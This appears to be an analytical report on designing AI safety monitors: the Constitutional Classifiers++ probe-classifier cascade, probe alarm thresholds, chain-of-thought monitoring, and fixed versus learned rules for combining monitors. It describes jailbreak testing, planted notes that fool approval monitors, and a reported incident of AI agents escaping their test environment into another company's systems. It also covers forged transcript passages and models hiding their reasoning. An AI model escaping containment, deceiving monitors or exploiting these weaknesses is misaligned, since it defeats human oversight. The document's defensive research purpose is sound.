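*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies, and attackers could disguise a request so that neither looked harmful on its own. A single classifier that reads the messages and replies together did better but cost 50% more to run, so the developers put a probe in front of it.

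The system works as follows:

1. While Claude writes a reply, the probe repeatedly scores the exchange. It averages its recent scores, so that one odd word does not count for much.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply goes out and the classifier never sees it. If the score passes the threshold, the system escalates the exchange. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the escalated exchange and gives its own score.
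4. The system combines the two scores, both on a log-odds scale:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is high enough, the system refuses.

For a month starting December 1, 2025, the developers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which records decisions without applying them. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. If the probe alone had triggered refusals at the same threshold, Claude would have refused 5.5% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the escalation to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it.

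### What the improvements compare

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first version of the system, published in 2025. But the researchers' own version of that older design had a refusal rate much lower than 0.38%.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
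| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

By these figures, the refusal rate was about a third lower with the final design than with the older one, and lower still with the two intermediate designs. The rates come from different periods and Claude models, so small differences may not mean much.

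The saving in compute is clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 29 times less than the older design. A newer, more efficient classifier cuts compute about threefold relative to the single exchange classifier, and most of the remaining saving comes from running it on little of the traffic.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system, in about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious jailbreak, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One success is too few to rank the designs. Testers would still have had a 48% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in that many attempts if the final system were only as strong as the two-classifier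 cascade, and a 12% chance if it were only as strong as the older design.

### Where the weights came from

Cunningham and colleagues combined monitors in pairs and used the test set itself to choose the weights that minimised successful attacks for each pair, so the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. For the probe and the small classifier, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. The researchers do not explain how they chose weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for the final system, which guards a newer model than the one in these experiments.

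The exact numbers probably matter little, as with Dawes's equal weights. The choice of monitors mattered more. Adding the probe to the classifier helped much more than adding a second classifier, and the probe's scores agreed less with the first classifier's than the second classifier's did.

Neither score has a cap, so a high enough probe score can override the classifier in the second stage. Suppose the system refuses at a final score of 2. If the classifier score is −3, which corresponds to about a 5% chance that the exchange is harmful, a probe score of 6.1 would still lead to a refusal. The probe therefore does more than escalate exchanges to the second stage, where it has slightly more weight than the classifier.

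### An escalating signal with a veto

The probe also has a veto, because the system can refuse only exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 90% of harmful exchanges, the system can't detect more than 90% of them, however good the classifier is. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, warned that an attacker who fools the weak first stage doesn't have to fool the stronger one.

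The same study found that a veto can help under ordinary conditions. A first stage that needs little compute, followed by the best classifier, sometimes did slightly better than that classifier alone. The two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed more of the classifier's false alarms than its correct detections.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that consults a language model only when a probe is uncertain. When the probe is confident, it decides alone whether a case is harmful or harmless. The system used the language model in less than 10% of cases and still missed fewer harmful ones than the language model did by itself. Letting a probe decide alone saves even more computing than using it only to escalate cases to another monitor, but it is safe only if the probe's confident alarms are nearly always right.

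### A probe that ranked well and caught nothing

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested how much a probe's ranking accuracy reveals about its alarms, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent read a tool's output that contained planted instructions, and the probe had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times.

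The probe had an AUC of 0.92, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. Gao then used separate cases to set a threshold that would raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. When the limit was 10%, it caught four.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe case. A random unsafe case then outranks a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUC, which averages over all thresholds, is 0.92. But an alarm uses a single threshold, and one that allows only 5% false alarms must be set above every unsafe case, so it catches none of them.

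Part of the gap in Gao's test may arise because the AUC compares single attempts, while the alarm covers a case of ten attempts. A second probe, which read only the last token before the agent acted, caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting. But at the 10% setting its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

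Gao decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases. The study had fewer, so Gao labels the result insufficiently supported. The study also used one small model and one kind of attack, so it does not show that probes generally fail. Anthropic's probe also differs from Gao's because it looks for harmful content instead of predicting an agent's next action. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using probes as gates. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and at a similar setting, a probe like Gao's would have sent none of the unsafe cases to the second stage.

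Training a probe specifically to separate cases at low false-alarm rates can help. Gao tried this on another test, predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The probe's AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting detected 57% of cases instead of 72%.

### Why ten chances turn 5% into 40%

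A monitor may check an agent many times during one task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks will raise at least one false alarm on 40.1% of safe tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 checks, this rises to 64%.

Running one monitor ten times during a task is another case of the OR rule, like running ten monitors once. Repeated checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the true share of tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks always cause the alarms, to 50%, if no two alarms fall on the same task. If the ten checks were independent, developers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check to keep the rate at 5% per task.

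Gao avoids the problem by taking the highest score among the safe attempts in each case and setting the threshold on those maximums. Developers must first decide what counts as one case. A system that retries failed tasks gives its monitor more chances to raise a false alarm than one that runs each task once.

### Why a 5% limit needs 59 safe cases

Suppose developers score some safe cases and set the alarm threshold at the highest score. They want to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future safe cases will exceed it. The threshold is too low only if none of the collected cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of safe cases. With *m* independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ.

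With 58 cases the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%, so 59 is the minimum. A 10% limit needs 29 cases, and a 1% limit needs 299. For a limit of 0.05%, like the flag rate of Anthropic's system, developers would need about 6,000 cases.

Setting an alarm threshold requires enough independent safe cases, and ten runs of one task don't count as ten. In a test on web tasks, Gao had a probe with an AUC of 0.87 but only 23 independent safe cases, so the method set no threshold. The false-alarm rate was zero only because the probe could not raise an alarm. A company with millions of conversations can easily collect enough safe cases for ordinary traffic, but a team testing a new kind of agent may not be able to.

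Collecting enough cases guarantees the false-alarm rate only if future cases resemble the ones collected, and it doesn't ensure that the alarm detects anything.

### Reasoning that can only count against a model

If an agent writes that it will delete some logs so that nobody notices, the text is strong evidence of misbehaviour. If it writes nothing suspicious, it may still be misbehaving without writing about it. Developers can therefore give written reasoning a one-way role, in which it can count against the model but cannot clear it.

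Evidence scores show when this makes sense. Suppose a reasoning monitor flags 60% of runs in which an agent misbehaves and 0.1% of the rest, the same rates as signal A. A flag then scores 6.40 and the absence of a flag scores −0.92. If a newer model writes down less of its reasoning, the monitor might flag only 20% of bad runs and still 0.1% of the rest. The scores would then be 5.30 and −0.22, so the absence of a flag would lose about three quarters of its evidential weight, while a flag would lose less than a fifth.

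A learned system that kept the old weights would then estimate the odds of misbehaviour at half their true level whenever the reasoning looked innocent. The one-way role gives innocent-looking reasoning a score of zero, which overstates the odds by a factor of 2.5 with the original model and 1.25 with the newer one. Overstating the odds leads to more false alarms, but the increase is much smaller once the monitor works badly.

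*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in reasoning monitors alongside other safety methods, but warns that these monitors miss some misbehaviour. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates both halves of the rule. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But METR, an outside evaluator, found false passages in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries,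 so a clean transcript would not have cleared the agents.

Incriminating text can be false too. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) planted notes in an agent's explanation of a payment, such as a fake warning that the supplier was under investigation. These notes led small language-model monitors to block many correct payments, though Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored them. If suspicious text alone could shut an agent down, anyone able to plant such text could shut down the agent. Suspicious text is safer as an escalating signal, which prompts someone to check the action record.

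The one-way role can also discard a true explanation. An agent that deletes files may have written in its reasoning that the user asked for it. A reviewer can check this in the conversation, which contains the user's request. The reasoning can't clear the agent by itself, but it helps the reviewer find evidence that can.

### What laboratories expect from their monitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and later training could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect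 but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read activations. Anthropic already uses some in production, but in December 2026 the team did not consider its interpretability tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

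That assessment suits an escalating or corroborating role, not a sole trigger or a veto. The probe in the classifier system can stop any refusal, but it has a narrow task, and its developers had thousands of labelled jailbreaks to test it on. There is no comparable set of known cases for testing a tool meant to reveal any hidden intention.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees the same trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. As they weaken, a rule that required suspicious reasoning before anyone could stop an agent would gradually become a veto on stopping it, like a rule that waits for radar to confirm a missile the radar can't detect.

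### When a monitor is off

OpenAI's reasoning monitor could not raise an alarm in July because it was not running. Designers therefore need a rule for when a monitor is not running, as well as for when it runs and raises no alarm. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends an explicit cautious default for each way a source can fail to return a result. In its example, a program holds every payment until both a set of rules and a language model have checked it, so a breakdown in either check stops payments instead of letting them through.

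In that design, adding a source can only make the outcome stricter, but the sources' false alarms add up. Five independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together hold 4.9% of harmless actions. A false alarm that holds a payment for an hour may do little harm, but one that stops an agent running a power grid could do a lot.

### Fixed rules and fitted weights on the same monitors

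Nobody appears to have directly compared fixed roles with learned fusion in a published test on the full mix of classifiers, probes, reasoning monitors and action records, and only partial tests exist for monitors of AI systems. Canale compared the two approaches on network intrusion signals, and the learned model detected more attacks within a fixed number of false alarms.

Gao compared a text monitor, a probe and a learned combination of the two. The table shows detection rates at the 5% setting, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets. The probe in the last row read only the last token.

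| What the monitor had to predict | Text | Probe | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% (0.3%) | 50% (1.0%) | 64% (0.7%) |
| Whether the model will refuse | 61% (4.7%) | 72% (1.8%) | 72% (2.4%) |
| Whether the agent will follow planted instructions | 5% (2.7%) | 5% (0%) | 3% (0%) |

The combination clearly beat its better component in only one of the three tests. Gao did not test a fixed rule such as "either may raise the alarm".

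*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) did test that rule, on all 21 pairs of seven safety monitors. When two monitors each falsely flagged 1% of harmless requests, together they flagged 1.8%. The researchers tightened the thresholds to bring each pair back to 1%, then compared flagging a request when either monitor did with averaging the two monitors' rankings. Averaging helped one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which then missed 133 of 344 requests instead of 163. It worsened every pair that included the weak monitor Llama Guard 3. Learned weights could have given that monitor less influence, so this result is evidence only against equal weighting.

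*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested a rule that required a monitor of internal features and a hand-written check to agree. Together they caught every case without a false alarm, but the internal monitor added nothing in that test. The hand-written check had no false alarms on its own, and because both had to agree, it must also have caught every case.

Zanolini's study of payments comes closest to a direct comparison. Four small language models each checked an agent's proposed payment against three sources: the invoice, the company's record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. This gave 12 monitors, each reading one source. The fixed rule approved a payment if monitors reading at least two different sources approved it. The best competing rule was a vote that weighted each monitor by its accuracy on training cases, much as the Chair–Varshney rule does.

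| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Vote with fitted weights | 7.4% | 0.1% |

The fixed rule did better because attackers could fool the monitors in two ways. A forged invoice fooled only the monitors that read it, but a planted note could persuade monitors on all three sources to block a correct payment. If only two monitors still approved after reading the note, a vote would need a low threshold to let the payment through. The four monitors that read a forged invoice could then approve a fraud. No set of weights can accept every pair of monitors from different sources while rejecting every group from a single source, just as none could express the earlier rule of "A and B, or C and D".

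Zanolini set the hypotheses and pass marks in advance and ran the test on new payments and attacks. The fixed rule also stayed ahead when a family of attacks was missing from the training data, though in three of four such tests its lead fell below the five points Zanolini set as the minimum meaningful difference.

The fixed rule failed a harder test in which one planted note fooled ten of the 12 monitors. Because the two that still approved correct payments both read the invoice, no rule for those 12 monitors could have approved correct payments under that attack while rejecting every fraud based on a forged invoice. Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compared the payment with the supplier record, solved the problem because planted text could not change its result. The fixed rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best voting rule.

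When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were the monitors, planted notes did not affect them, so the weighted votes and the two-source rule both made no errors on the held-out cases. A rule that required approval from all three sources blocked 31% of correct payments.

These results favour fixed roles over weighted votes when designers know which monitors an attacker can fool together. They are weaker evidence against learning in general, because a model trained on combinations of monitors could learn the two-source rule from enough attacks. Payments are also unusually easy to check, because an account number can be compared with the supplier's record, while there is no outside record of what an AI system intends.

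Designers who applied the two-source rule to Anthropic's system would also have to decide what counts as a source. The probe and the classifier both depend on the same exchange, so they might count as one source under the rule. Yet their errors differ enough that together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.
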